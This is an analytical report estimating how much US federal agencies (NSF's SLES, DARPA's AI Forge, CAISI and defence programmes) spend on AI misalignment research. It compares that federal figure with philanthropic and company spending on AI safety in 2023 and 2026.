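The alternative to reading awards one at a time is to list the programmes whose purpose fits, look up how much each one spends in a year, and add the amounts. This takes an afternoon, whereas reading awards takes weeks, and even a careful reader can't always classify an award from its abstract. Adding up programmes also includes work that leaves no award record, such as the tests that NIST's own staff run on AI models.

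The formula is the same, but applied to programmes instead of awards. An estimator has to choose perhaps ten weights instead of several thousand, but a small mistake in any one can change the total by millions of dollars.

### Two errors that can hide each other

Adding up programme budgets counts irrelevant awards in the listed programmes and misses relevant awards in all the others. The first error raises the total and the second lowers it, so the total can look plausible even when both errors are large.

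Suppose agencies spend $30 million on misalignment research in one year, $12 million of it through programmes with "safe" in their names and $18 million through general ones. The safety programmes also spend $18 million on other subjects, like sensor noise and bad weather. Adding up the safety programmes' budgets gives the correct total of $30 million, but only because their spending on other subjects happens to equal the misalignment spending in the general programmes. If Congress closes the safety programmes the next year, the estimate drops to zero, while actual spending on misalignment research drops only to $18 million.

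The awards this method misses are probably a serious problem at NSF, since the Federation of American Scientists' sample suggested that most trustworthy AI money came through general programmes. For example, Serena Booth's award for research on inferring what people mean by imperfect instructions came from CAREER, which supports early-career faculty in every field NSF funds and so wouldn't be on a list of AI safety programmes.

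Shared resources are easy to overcount. Congress provided $30 million in fiscal 2026 for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The resource gives researchers access to computing power and data. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to make it permanent, said researchers need this access to "develop safe and trustworthy AI", as quoted in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Some of them surely study misalignment, but that phrase doesn't justify counting the whole $30 million, which also supports other research.

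### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (SLES) is probably the closest NSF has come to a named programme for misalignment research. In its 2023 solicitation, NSF planned $10 million a year for fiscal 2023 and 2024, with about nine awards each year.

A learning-enabled system is anything with a machine learning component, which could be a medical device, a drone or a large language model. NSF wanted research that would let developers support safety claims with evidence from mathematical proof or careful testing. Its list of undesirable behaviours includes crashes, unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions, and "competently achieving unintended objectives", a good short description of misalignment. NSF also invited new methods for "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models".

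The rest of the text is mostly about robustness. The kinds of safety NSF names are robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare extreme events, safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings and reliability under human error. A project could meet every requirement without addressing a system's aims.

NSF excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries" and projects that would increase safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on ordinary measures such as accuracy. The second exclusion is useful to an estimator because more accurate models are often safer, so much ordinary AI research could otherwise have qualified.

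The six invented university projects from the comparison of sorting rules illustrate possible values of w. The teams working on adversarial images and hidden triggers would be ineligible because both study attackers. The other four teams could apply if they wrote a suitable safety plan. They work on a driving system in snow, a drone controller, reverse-engineering a language model, and a robot that learns from human feedback. Only the human feedback project counts as misalignment research by stated aim, so with equal awards w would be 0.25. Sorting by method adds the reverse-engineering project and raises w to 0.5.

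Those values are only illustrations, and the real value depends on which projects NSF chose. NSF told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES:", so a title search should return nearly all of the awards. The search has to match those letters anywhere in the title, because NSF puts "Collaborative Research:" in front when several universities share a project. The programme's federal assistance number, 47.070, doesn't single out these awards, because it covers everything CISE funds.

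A workable rule would give an award full weight if the main problem in its abstract is a system pursuing unintended objectives, half weight if that is one of several problems, and no weight if the abstract mentions only unfamiliar conditions, noise or uncertainty. If the roughly 18 planned awards were equal in size, moving one from zero to full weight would change w by about 0.06.

General statements about safety should not count under the rule. NSF required every proposal to include a section called "Safety Plan" and an explanation of why safety was critical to the system, and it returned proposals that lacked these parts without reading them. An abstract on braking in snow will therefore probably mention safety as much as one on deceptive models.

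The yearly amount also needs care. At each of the two application deadlines NSF planned to make up to five standard grants of up to $800,000 for three years, and up to four larger ones of up to $1.5 million for four years. If every project got the maximum, one round would cost 5 × $0.8 million + 4 × $1.5 million = $10 million, exactly the planned yearly budget. Assuming that each round's projects began the October after its deadline, the amounts in millions of dollars would be:

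| Fiscal year | Planned new awards | Annualised value |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 10.0 | 2.8 |
| 2025 | 0 | 5.7 |
| 2026 | 0 | 5.7 |
| 2027 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 2028 | 0 | 1.5 |

Both columns add up to $20 million. An estimate for fiscal 2026 that lists SLES at "$10 million a year" gives the programme nearly double the correct amount, and one that omits SLES because the programme has ended is $5.7 million too low. The true amounts are probably slightly larger, since NSF announced the first round as a $10.9 million investment.

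Part of this money was private. The solicitation gives no split between NSF and its partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. If the partners supplied $5 million of the $20 million, s would be 0.75 and the fiscal 2026 amount would fall to about $4.3 million. With w between 0.25 and 0.5, SLES would then add between $1.1 million and $2.1 million to the total for misalignment research.

NSF planned SLES for only two fiscal years and has since archived the solicitation. In 2026 NSF returned to some of the same subjects with AI Forge, though for a very different customer.

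### AI Forge

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a technology programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", led by DARPA in collaboration with CAISI and NSF. The recommendation did not include a budget. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that guides the resulting programme, quotes the recommendation as the source of the programme's three research areas.

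DARPA, NSF and CAISI drew up the research agenda partly at a workshop in January 2026. Eight leading AI companies attended, along with chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. On 1 June 2026 the three agencies launched the programme with a list of 15 challenges for university teams. DARPA is funding the work because it considers these problems important for national security but not immediately profitable for companies.

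The challenges provide a way to estimate w before any awards exist. The table counts a challenge if one of DARPA's stated reasons for the research is a system departing from what its developers or operators intended.

| Area | Challenge | Counts as misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Finding the internal causes of a model's behaviour | No |
| Interpretability | Explaining failures that develop over many steps | No |
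| Interpretability | Producing explanations automatically | No |
| Interpretability | Tracing the decisions of AI agents | Yes |
| Interpretability | Evaluating AI systems that do science | No |
| Control | Verifiable steerability | Yes |
| Control | Provenance of AI components | Half |
| Control | Secure sandboxing | Yes |
| Control | Runtime control | Yes |
| Control | Predictive evaluation | Yes |
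| Robustness | Compromised training data | No |
| Robustness | Adaptive attackers | No |
| Robustness | Attacks on groups of agents | No |
| Robustness | Attacks on systems that keep learning | No |
| Robustness | Benchmarks for robustness | No |

That makes 5.5 out of 15, or a w of about 0.37. Provenance counts for half because DARPA mainly wants to track where a system's parts came from, but mentions misalignment among the problems that can spread from one part to another. Counting all interpretability and control research would give 10 out of 15, or 0.67.

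DARPA's "control" category covers building systems that "reliably execute human intent" as well as safeguards against a misaligned system. Its description of steerability starts with goals that developers specified badly or that a model learned wrongly. An estimator who excludes all control work from misalignment research would therefore leave out some of the programme's most relevant work.

The weight of 0.37 assumes that money will be spread evenly over the challenges, which may not happen. A university can submit only one abstract per cycle, on a single challenge, and a governing council chooses the winners. Defence against attackers is an obvious priority for a military agency. If the council picked only robustness projects in a given year, w would be zero for that year, even if DARPA had written a lot about intent.

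The challenges have already changed. *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page from GovSignals, which operates the programme's online platform, lists nine for the second cycle. It adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which covers checking difficult AI results and justifying continued trust in a system. Three of the nine concern control, including one on AI systems that do research and development by themselves. DARPA plans to revise its report every six months, so an estimator needs to weight each cycle separately.

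#### How much it might cost

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information that the agency sent to universities on the day of the launch, gives a range of "$750K to $3M or higher" per project, for projects of up to a year. DARPA expected to make "several" such awards each year. Companies that advise applicants have circulated a figure of $750,000 to $3 million, which is accurate and comes from this document.

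The first cycle had a lower cap of $1.5 million per project, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. The cap included salaries and overhead but not computing. Applicants had to list their computing needs separately, with no fixed maximum, so a project's full cost could be considerably higher.

Neither DARPA nor NSF appears to have published a total budget. A rough range is still possible if "several" means between four and eight:

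| Projects a year | Cost of each | Yearly total | Misalignment research at w = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $750,000 | $3 million | $1.1 million |
| 6 | $1.5 million | $9 million | $3.3 million |
| 8 | $3 million | $24 million | $8.8 million |

The middle row is the most plausible because it uses the cap from an actual call for proposals. All three rows leave out computing and the cost of running the programme.

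There is little to count so far. DARPA says nearly 130 institutions answered the request for information, and GovSignals lists 129 participants in the research forum that followed. The first cycle has closed to applicants, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, but the forum's page shows no active projects or published results. New calls should come about every six months.

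#### Finding the awards later

AI Forge awards will be hard to find with an ordinary search of university grants. Riverside Research, which administers the calls for proposals, negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The main federal award will therefore probably go to Riverside, with the universities listed as subaward recipients.

NSF's contribution could be hard to trace too. NSF's report of the launch quotes Erwin Gianchandani, who heads the agency's directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships. Any NSF money may therefore come from that directorate, in which case a study limited to CISE, like the Federation's, would miss it.

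DARPA says the programme will give universities access to powerful models and large amounts of computing. AI companies may donate some of this access, and its market value would then count towards the cost of the research but not towards federal spending.

### CAISI's budget

At least six figures for CAISI and its budget are easy to confuse:

| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most Congress set aside for CAISI in fiscal 2026 |
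| $11.0 million | NIST's starting point for its fiscal 2027 request |
| $20 million | Yearly amount in a House bill, for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| $28.0 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $55 million | The least Congress set aside for all of NIST's AI research in fiscal 2026 |
| $100 million | Yearly amount in an amendment that its sponsor withdrew |

The $55 million figure is the most likely to mislead, because some descriptions of the 2026 budget attribute it to CAISI. According to the statement accompanying the spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to expanding that work through CAISI. The $55 million is therefore a minimum for the whole agency. This reading fits well with NITRD's estimate that NIST's AI funding totalled $55.5 million in fiscal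 2025.

NIST's own budget officials give a slightly different starting figure. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes an increase for CAISI from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. It doesn't explain the extra $1 million, which could come from elsewhere in NIST's budget. Either figure is good enough for an estimate this rough.

It is harder to estimate how much of the $10 million pays for misalignment research. Congress gave the purposes as "AI research, standards, and testing" without dividing the money among them. Testing counts only if it checks whether a system is pursuing the wrong aims, since the definition includes research to detect misalignment. Writing a standard for how companies report their test results wouldn't count.

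NIST's plans for the fiscal 2027 increase suggest that only a small share would go to misalignment research. Gates and Szakal list testing and research related to cybersecurity and to chemical and biological threats, analysis of leading Chinese models, and assessments of how far AI has advanced. The work on threats mostly concerns misuse by a model's users. In November 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre asked for public comment on a draft about measuring "uplift". This also concerns users, since the term usually refers to how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it.

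However, CAISI helped set the AI Forge agenda, which includes work on systems that depart from human intent, and staff time spent on that is relevant. A strict reading of the budget documents would put w at 0, because none of the subjects they list is misalignment. Someone who thinks the centre does more on misalignment than its budget request shows might use 0.3, which would add $3 million. There is no published breakdown that would show which value is right.

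#### The House bill and the new name

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill, which would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for six years. An authorisation approves spending, but the agency gets no money until an appropriations law provides it, so the $120 million total doesn't belong in any estimate of past or current spending.

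Obernolte thought the figure in his own bill was too low. Roll Call reports that he proposed raising it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, also supported a higher amount. A draft from the committee (2026) would allow a study of whether the centre should move out of NIST and how much funding it should get.

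CAISI's funding has changed less often than its name. Formerly the US AI Safety Institute, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)*. The House bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, again abbreviated CAISI. Counting each name as a separate centre could include the same budget two or three times.

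### Defence and intelligence programmes

Defence agencies fund a lot of research on making AI dependable, but most of it is hard to classify as misalignment research. In *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, DARPA says it invested more than $2 billion in AI from 2018 onwards through its AI Next campaign, and that a later initiative, AI Forward, concentrates on trustworthiness. It also estimates that about 70% of its programmes benefit from AI or machine learning. Because so many programmes involve AI, neither the $2 billion nor NITRD's figure of $323.9 million for DARPA in fiscal 2025 indicates how much goes to any one kind of safety research.

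A list of named programmes would probably start with three:

- Explainable AI (XAI), a DARPA programme on models that can explain their decisions to the people using them.
- Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a DARPA programme on defending models against inputs designed to fool them.
- TrojAI, an IARPA programme on detecting hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model.

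XAI, GARD and TrojAI all have a w of 0 when sorted by stated aim. XAI's purpose was to help users understand a system and judge when to trust it, while GARD and TrojAI are about attackers. Their budgets therefore don't affect a strict estimate, whether they were $5 million a year or $50 million. They matter a great deal under other rules, because sorting by method would include XAI and TrojAI, and sorting by failure would include TrojAI.

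Estimates that include DARPA programmes should use the yearly amounts in the budget justification books the agency sends to Congress. These books break down research accounts by programme and list past spending separately from requests. Announcements are a poor substitute because they often give a total for several years or only the value of one contract.

One contract reveals little about a programme's size, as with SABER, a newer DARPA programme on securing battlefield AI. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* records an award of $4,699,075 on 1 February 2026. That is nearly half the maximum CAISI could receive in fiscal 2026, but it isn't a yearly budget. SABER may have several contractors, and this one may spend the money over several years. The contract number, HR001126CE029, is more useful than the amount alone because an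 estimator can use it to look up later payments in USAspending.

SABER's title refers to the security and robustness of military systems, which suggests a weight of 0 if programmes are weighted by their stated aims. In the Moment, DARPA's programme on automated decision aids, would add to the total only under a broader definition of alignment.

#### What classified work hides

IARPA describes many of its research programmes publicly and its researchers publish papers, so an estimator can often learn what a programme studied. But the programmes' detailed budgets are classified, as is most of the intelligence budget, and better searching can't fill that gap, so TrojAI's purpose is easier to establish than its cost.

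Other projects may have no public description. An agency that wants to use a language model on secret material has good reason to test whether the model will follow instructions, and it would probably keep both the test and the result secret. Public records can't show whether agencies spend nothing on such work or tens of millions of dollars a year.

AI Forge's sponsors include IARPA, Cyber Command and the special operations command, but according to GovSignals, all proposed work must qualify as fundamental research and teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences. Later projects might be less visible, because DARPA asked universities in its request for information whether they could support classified research.

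The sensible way to handle classified spending is to state that the total excludes it. Adding a guess, such as 10% of the unclassified total, would make the estimate look more complete without making it more accurate. With classified spending excluded, a programme list gives a minimum only for documented spending, and only if its weights are not too high.

### A total for fiscal 2026

With the amounts above, a list for fiscal 2026 would look like this, in millions of dollars:

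| Programme | Full yearly amount | Strict weights | Generous weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLES | 5.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AI Forge projects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CAISI | 10.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **15.7** | **1.1** | **5.1** |

The SLES row assumes that a quarter of the money was private and uses weights of 0.25 and 0.5. The CAISI row uses weights of 0 and 0.3. AI Forge is counted as zero because it had no active projects, although DARPA may already have committed money to Riverside Research. The table omits XAI, GARD, TrojAI and SABER because their weight is zero based on their stated aims.

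Even the generous total is less than a third of the unweighted one. Anyone who used this list to claim that the government spends about $16 million a year on misalignment research would be reporting two budgets that mostly pay for other things. The claim could still be close to the truth, because the list omits every relevant award in NSF's general programmes, but only by luck, as in the invented $30 million example.

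The fiscal 2027 total could reach $41.3 million before weighting, more than two and a half times the fiscal 2026 amount. It would consist of $4.3 million in annualised SLES awards, $9 million for six AI Forge projects and the $28.0 million requested for CAISI. Most of the increase comes from the CAISI request, which Congress may not grant. If CAISI received $10 million again, the total would be $23.3 million.

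Adding keyword search results to a programme total would count SLES awards twice, because they appear in both. An estimator can avoid this by replacing the SLES budget with the individual awards, merging the two lists by award number, and keeping a programme-level entry only for in-house work like CAISI's. The SLES awards can also help test the search, since the "SLES:" prefix identifies them without relying on the search terms. If the search misses six of the 18, its recall elsewhere is probably worse, because applicants to general programmes had less reason to use safety vocabulary than applicants to a safety programme.

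## Published estimates of the federal share of AI safety funding

The federal programmes listed for fiscal 2026 total about $16 million before weighting. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with other funders' spending that would show whether this is a large share of AI safety funding. The closest source is *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post Stephen McAleese first published in 2023. It lists funders individually, including one federal programme, so readers can calculate a federal share from its 2023 totals.

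### McAleese's figures for 2023

McAleese was interested in risks from advanced AI, especially risks to human survival, so the analysis focuses on the leading AI companies and on donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money.

McAleese estimated donors' spending by adding up the grants in their public databases. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million. Each grant counts in full in the year it was made, so all of an $11 million, five-year grant that Open Philanthropy made in 2021 counts toward 2021.

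Companies publish no such database, so McAleese guessed the size of each safety team and multiplied it by the cost of employing one person. That cost is roughly twice the median salary, to allow for taxes, benefits, offices and computing. For OpenAI, a team of 5 to 20 people at about $600,000 each gave a range of $2.9 million to $20 million. Adding Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company called Conjecture brought the estimate to $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

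Doubling wages is a compromise between the ratios of total expenses to wages at two non-profits, which were 1.6 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 at Redwood Research. Using 3.3 for the companies would raise the $32 million estimate to about $53 million. McAleese thought the original estimate was probably too low because companies like OpenAI spend much more on computing than non-profits do.

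The main amounts for 2023 are:

| Source | Millions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 46 | Grant database |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30 | Published grants |
| AI companies | 32 | Staff numbers and salaries |
| NSF | 10 | Announced budget for SLES |
| Other academic research | 1 | Rough model |
| **Total** | **119** | |

If all of NSF's $10 million was federal, the federal share was 10 / 119, or about 8%.

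Some of the $10 million was private, though. McAleese writes that Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the $20 million NSF planned to spend over two years. Without that quarter, the federal part would be $7.5 million a year and the share about 6%. McAleese doesn't subtract it from the 2023 figure for academia, which is $11 million and includes the full $10 million from NSF plus $1 million for everything else. If Open Philanthropy's database also lists its contribution to NSF, the $119 million includes the same money twice, but removing the duplicate would barely change the share.

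### What the 8% leaves out

The 8% is only one programme's share. The calculation includes no spending by NIST or the defence agencies, and it includes NSF's ordinary grants only if they are part of the $1 million for other academic research.

That makes the comparison uneven. Open Philanthropy's $46 million includes $2.6 million for interpretability research at EleutherAI, a non-profit. McAleese's estimate would probably omit an NSF grant for the same research, because it started from a list of funders that includes NSF only through SLES. The Federation of American Scientists' sample implied that NSF's computing directorate spent about $6.9 million on interpretability in fiscal 2021. Adding that amount to both the federal money and the total would raise the federal share from 8% to 13%.

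The philanthropic figures have the opposite problem: they include a lot besides research. One of the largest grants McAleese lists for 2023 is $6.9 million in general support for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Another paid for a training programme, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $250,000 to the Campaign for Responsible AI. These grants are not closely comparable to a federal grant to a university laboratory.

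The estimated federal share depends about as much on the choice of denominator as on the choice of numerator. The figures in the table rest on the illustrative assumption that half of the philanthropic money paid for technical research.

| Denominator for 2023 | Total | Share if $10 million is federal | Share if $7.5 million is federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources plus smaller ones | $145 million | 7% | 5% |
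| Main sources | $119 million | 8% | 6% |
| Main sources without companies | $87 million | 11% | 9% |
| Technical research only | $81 million | 12% | 9% |
| Technical research without companies | $49 million | 20% | 15% |

The smaller sources in the first row include two $10 million funds that companies announced in the last three months of 2023. Little of that money could have reached researchers by December. But NSF's $10 million is also an announced amount, so excluding the companies' funds for that reason would also exclude most of the federal money.

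The sums can also be wrong. A reader of the post made a table of expected funding for 2024 and added it up to $169 million. Another reader pointed out that the total should be $189 million, a difference of $20 million, which is twice the yearly funding of NSF's programme.

### Academic money from $220,000 to $64 million

The $1 million for other academic research is the least certain estimate in the table. McAleese gives it a lower bound of $220,000 a year and an upper bound of $64 million, which is about 290 times higher.

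Most of that gap comes from whom each bound counts. The lower bound includes only academics connected to effective altruism, who are few. The upper bound adds all other academics, which could include anyone whose research on robustness or transparency might help. McAleese chose $1 million as a conservative guess, partly because donors like Open Philanthropy already fund most of the well-known academic safety groups, and including those groups under academia would count the grants twice.

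The upper bound makes the federal share very hard to pin down. With $64 million in place of $1 million, total funding for 2023 becomes $182 million. The federal share then depends on who paid for the academic work:

| Part of the $64 million that is US federal | Federal total | Federal share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 5% |
| 40% | $35.6 million | 20% |
| All | $74 million | 41% |

The middle row uses McAleese's general estimate that the federal government funds about 40% of basic scientific research. That figure is probably too high here because some of the academics work in Britain or other countries outside the US. Still, the same post can support a federal share of 5% or 20%, depending on a number that McAleese had to guess.

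### Leech's count of academics

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 forum post by Gavin Leech that McAleese cites, is one reason to take the higher figures seriously. Leech was responding to claims that fewer than 100 people worked on AI safety, or that the world spent about $9 million a year on it. Those estimates left out academics who worked on related problems for other reasons. Leech argued that these academics contribute at least roughly as much as effective altruists do, even after he heavily discounted their work.

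Leech started with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then estimated the relevant fraction of their work:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims to make current systems safe. CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with current safety. SL is the share of current safety research that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI. The result, SR, is the share of all academic AI research relevant to that long-term problem.

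As an example with invented percentages, suppose C is 90%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. Then SR is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0065, or 0.65%. With 90,000 academics, that is the equivalent of 585 people. Leech treated their work as 80% less effective than research aimed directly at the long-term problem, which leaves the equivalent of 117. For comparison, a review of safety research published in 2019 included about 110 researchers, most of them in or near effective altruism.

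SL appears in both parts of the formula, so the result is proportional to it. If only 1% of current safety research helps with advanced AI, the 117 becomes 12. People also disagree about SL more than any other number in the formula, because it depends on how much future AI will resemble today's.

Leech was confident that the academic contribution was notable but had little confidence in the particular estimates, and warned readers not to trust the model's averages. As a check, Leech listed nine useful ideas from academia, including methods for inferring a person's goals from behaviour.

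#### The replies

The most substantial objection came from a commenter called Buck, who thought that alignment needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else rarely solve its central problems. Buck estimated that effective altruists did about 70% of the work by value, and gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. In the invented example, if the 110 direct researchers did 70% of the work by value, the 585 academics would be equivalent to about 47 direct researchers, a discount of 92% instead of 80%.

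Buck also pointed out that Leech's nine academic ideas spanned about two decades, while Leech had named two ideas that effective altruists produced in 2019 alone and that seemed more important. Leech replied that the nine were only examples. That is fair, but a list of examples can't show how productive academia is.

Another commenter wasn't sure whether research done without advanced AI in mind is 10% or 98% less valuable. A third compared the argument to saying that animal welfare is well funded because many academics study animals. The comparison seems right about neglect, but it doesn't affect the accounting, because the money is spent on studying animals whether or not it improves their welfare.

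Another complaint was that Leech had left out too much industry work. A commenter who was helping to put AI systems into radiology clinics wrote that the count should include far more of it, because companies had strong commercial reasons to fix robustness problems. The same commenter thought that over 90% of research on explaining AI systems did little to show how they work.

Leech later wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". A federal estimate depends on the numbers, and these are hard to convert into dollars because the academics work in many countries and have many funders, and because the 80% is a discount for usefulness rather than a share of spending.

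### Philanthropic funding in 2025 and 2026

Philanthropic funding has grown so much since 2023 that McAleese's total is no use as a current denominator. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made about $400 million in public grants related to AI safety in 2025, nearly nine times McAleese's figure for 2023. It may give about $1 billion in 2026. The main philanthropic funders are, in millions of dollars:

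| Funder | 2025 | 2026 expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | **535** | **1,770** |

The second column is much less certain than the first. Longview's $350 million assumes that the second half of 2026 matches the first. The OpenAI Foundation has said it plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and the $250 million is a guess at how much of that will go to AI safety.

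These totals also cover far more than research. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic supports work on the welfare of AI systems. Some of Jaan Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund are legal restrictions on AI, such as liability laws. Coefficient's $400 million comes from two of its funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

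Technical research can be a small part of AI safety funding. Open Philanthropy's grant database shows about $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. That leaves about $9 million for everything else, including interpretability and robustness. In the same year, NSF planned $10 million in new SLES awards. If enough of those awards were relevant, the federal government may have been a fairly important funder of technical safety research outside AI companies, even though its share of all safety funding was small.

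Some of the money in the table may appear twice. Longview mainly advises other donors, who may report the same gifts themselves. Lightcone Commons gets part of its starting money from Tallinn, who also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors. Removing all of Lightcone's $20 million would lower the 2026 total by only about 1%, so any double counting there affects the total far less than the guesses about Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation do.

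### What companies spend

Company spending is now harder to estimate than philanthropy. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the companies' staffing and wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Olson called the investment in safety roles a "rounding error" compared with the money for making systems more powerful.

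At McAleese's $600,000 per person, 300 people in safety roles would cost $180 million a year, more than five times the estimate for 2023. This calculation is very loose because pay has probably changed and safety roles can include people who moderate content or write policy.

Even that figure could be much too low once computing is counted. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's filing for its public share sale, reports that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. If one thousandth of that computing went to safety experiments, it would be worth $800 million over the life of the contracts, and even one ten-thousandth would be worth $80 million. Nobody outside the company can say which fraction is closer, and staff might disagree about which experiments to count.

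Misalignment research is at least as hard to define in company spending as in federal awards. Training a model to follow instructions could reasonably count as either safety or product development, and companies have no grant abstracts for outsiders to read.

Leech expected academia to do more safety research over time and perhaps eventually contribute far more than effective altruists. So far the work seems to have moved away from universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that AI companies increasingly do this research, as do non-profits that have more money than universities and can move faster. A reply to Leech suggested that industry might get involved even if academia never did. Since most federal research grants for AI go to universities, this shift probably lowers the federal share even when agencies spend the same amount.

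### A federal share for 2026

More recent comparisons of federal and private money tend to cover AI as a whole. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the $3.3 billion figure for non-defence federal AI research in fiscal 2025 with private AI investment of over $109 billion in 2024. The federal figure is about 3% of the two combined. Neither amount is specific to safety, and private investment covers much more than research, so this percentage does not measure the federal share of safety funding.

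No newer estimate appears to include federal spending in a total for AI safety, so calculating a current share requires combining separate figures. The programmes listed for fiscal 2026 total $14.3 million if a quarter of the SLES money was private. This figure counts full programme budgets, without weighting them for misalignment, because the philanthropic totals also cover AI safety broadly.

The next table uses the expected philanthropic total for 2026 and the loose $180 million figure for company staff. As before, the technical rows are based on the assumption that half of the philanthropic money is for technical research.

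| Denominator for 2026 | Total | Federal share |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, companies and federal programmes | $1,964 million | 0.7% |
| Without companies | $1,784 million | 0.8% |
| Technical research, with companies | $1,079 million | 1.3% |
| Technical research, without companies | $899 million | 1.6% |

Using the 2025 philanthropic total instead, and leaving out companies, gives a federal share of 2.6%. Fiscal 2026 overlaps both calendar years, so the best match would be a mixture of the two, weighted towards 2026, which gives about 1%.

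The federal share has fallen from 8% in 2023 mostly because the philanthropic total is larger. The two large philanthropic funders in McAleese's total gave $76 million between them, while the seven in the newer table may give $1.77 billion. Agencies would have to spend about $170 million a year to bring the federal share back to 8% with that much philanthropic and company money.

The missing NSF awards could raise the 2026 share, but probably not to 8%. Based on the Federation's shares, NSF's computing directorate spent about $62 million on trustworthy AI in fiscal 2021, counting projects with any such aim. If it spent the same in 2026 and all of it counted, the share in the first row would rise from 0.7% to just under 4%. Even that would overstate the federal share, because the total would still exclude spending by companies and other funders on fairness and privacy.

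Dividing the strictly weighted federal total of $1.1 million by the $1.96 billion in the first row would give a misleading share of about 0.06%, because the federal total is a narrow count of misalignment research, while the larger total includes biosecurity grants and campaigns for liability laws. Nobody has applied the same strict weights to the private money, which would require reading several hundred grant descriptions and guessing at the companies' budgets.

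## Why plausible totals differ by orders of magnitude

Plausible annual totals for misalignment research and closely related work range from about $1 million to over $100 million, a spread of two orders of magnitude. Poor records explain some of the spread, but more of it comes from people counting different things.

### The totals side by side

This table runs from the narrowest count to the widest:

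| What the total covers | Millions of dollars a year | Fiscal years | Agencies | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLES, without private money | 7.5 | 2023–24 | NSF | Planned new awards |
| Interpretability | 6.9–14 | 2021 | CISE to all NSF | Share of actual AI funding |
| Interpretability and robustness | 28–56 | 2021 | CISE to all NSF | Share of actual AI funding |
| All trustworthy AI, primary aim | 34–105 | 2021 | CISE to all NSF | Share of actual AI funding |
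| Any trustworthy AI aim | 62–126 | 2021 | CISE to all NSF | Share of actual AI funding |
| All NSF AI research | 702 | 2021 | NSF | Actual funding |
| All federal AI research | 4,191 | 2025 | All that report to NITRD | Estimated budget authority |

The four rows with ranges use the Federation of American Scientists' shares, which come from awards made in fiscal 2018 to 2022. The lower figure in each range covers CISE alone, and the higher one covers all of NSF, on the assumption that the rest of the agency funds these subjects at CISE's rate.

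The SLES row excludes the $5 million in private money. Open Philanthropy's grant page confirms the amount and describes it as money for NSF to regrant.

The totals cover different kinds of money. NSF planned its SLES spending before it had chosen any projects, while NITRD (2026) based its 2025 estimate on the appropriations Congress enacted. The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 560, but the $4.19 billion figure is useful only as a rough ceiling on spending on misalignment research.

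The narrower rows aren't fully contained in the wider ones either. The Federation's example of an interpretability project is one that works out which features of a résumé make a ranking algorithm score it highly, which has little to do with misalignment. The "any aim" row also counts the full cost of projects that are mainly about something else. One of the Federation's examples is a new method that primarily aims to improve capabilities, does better on a benchmark, and happens to be easier to interpret.

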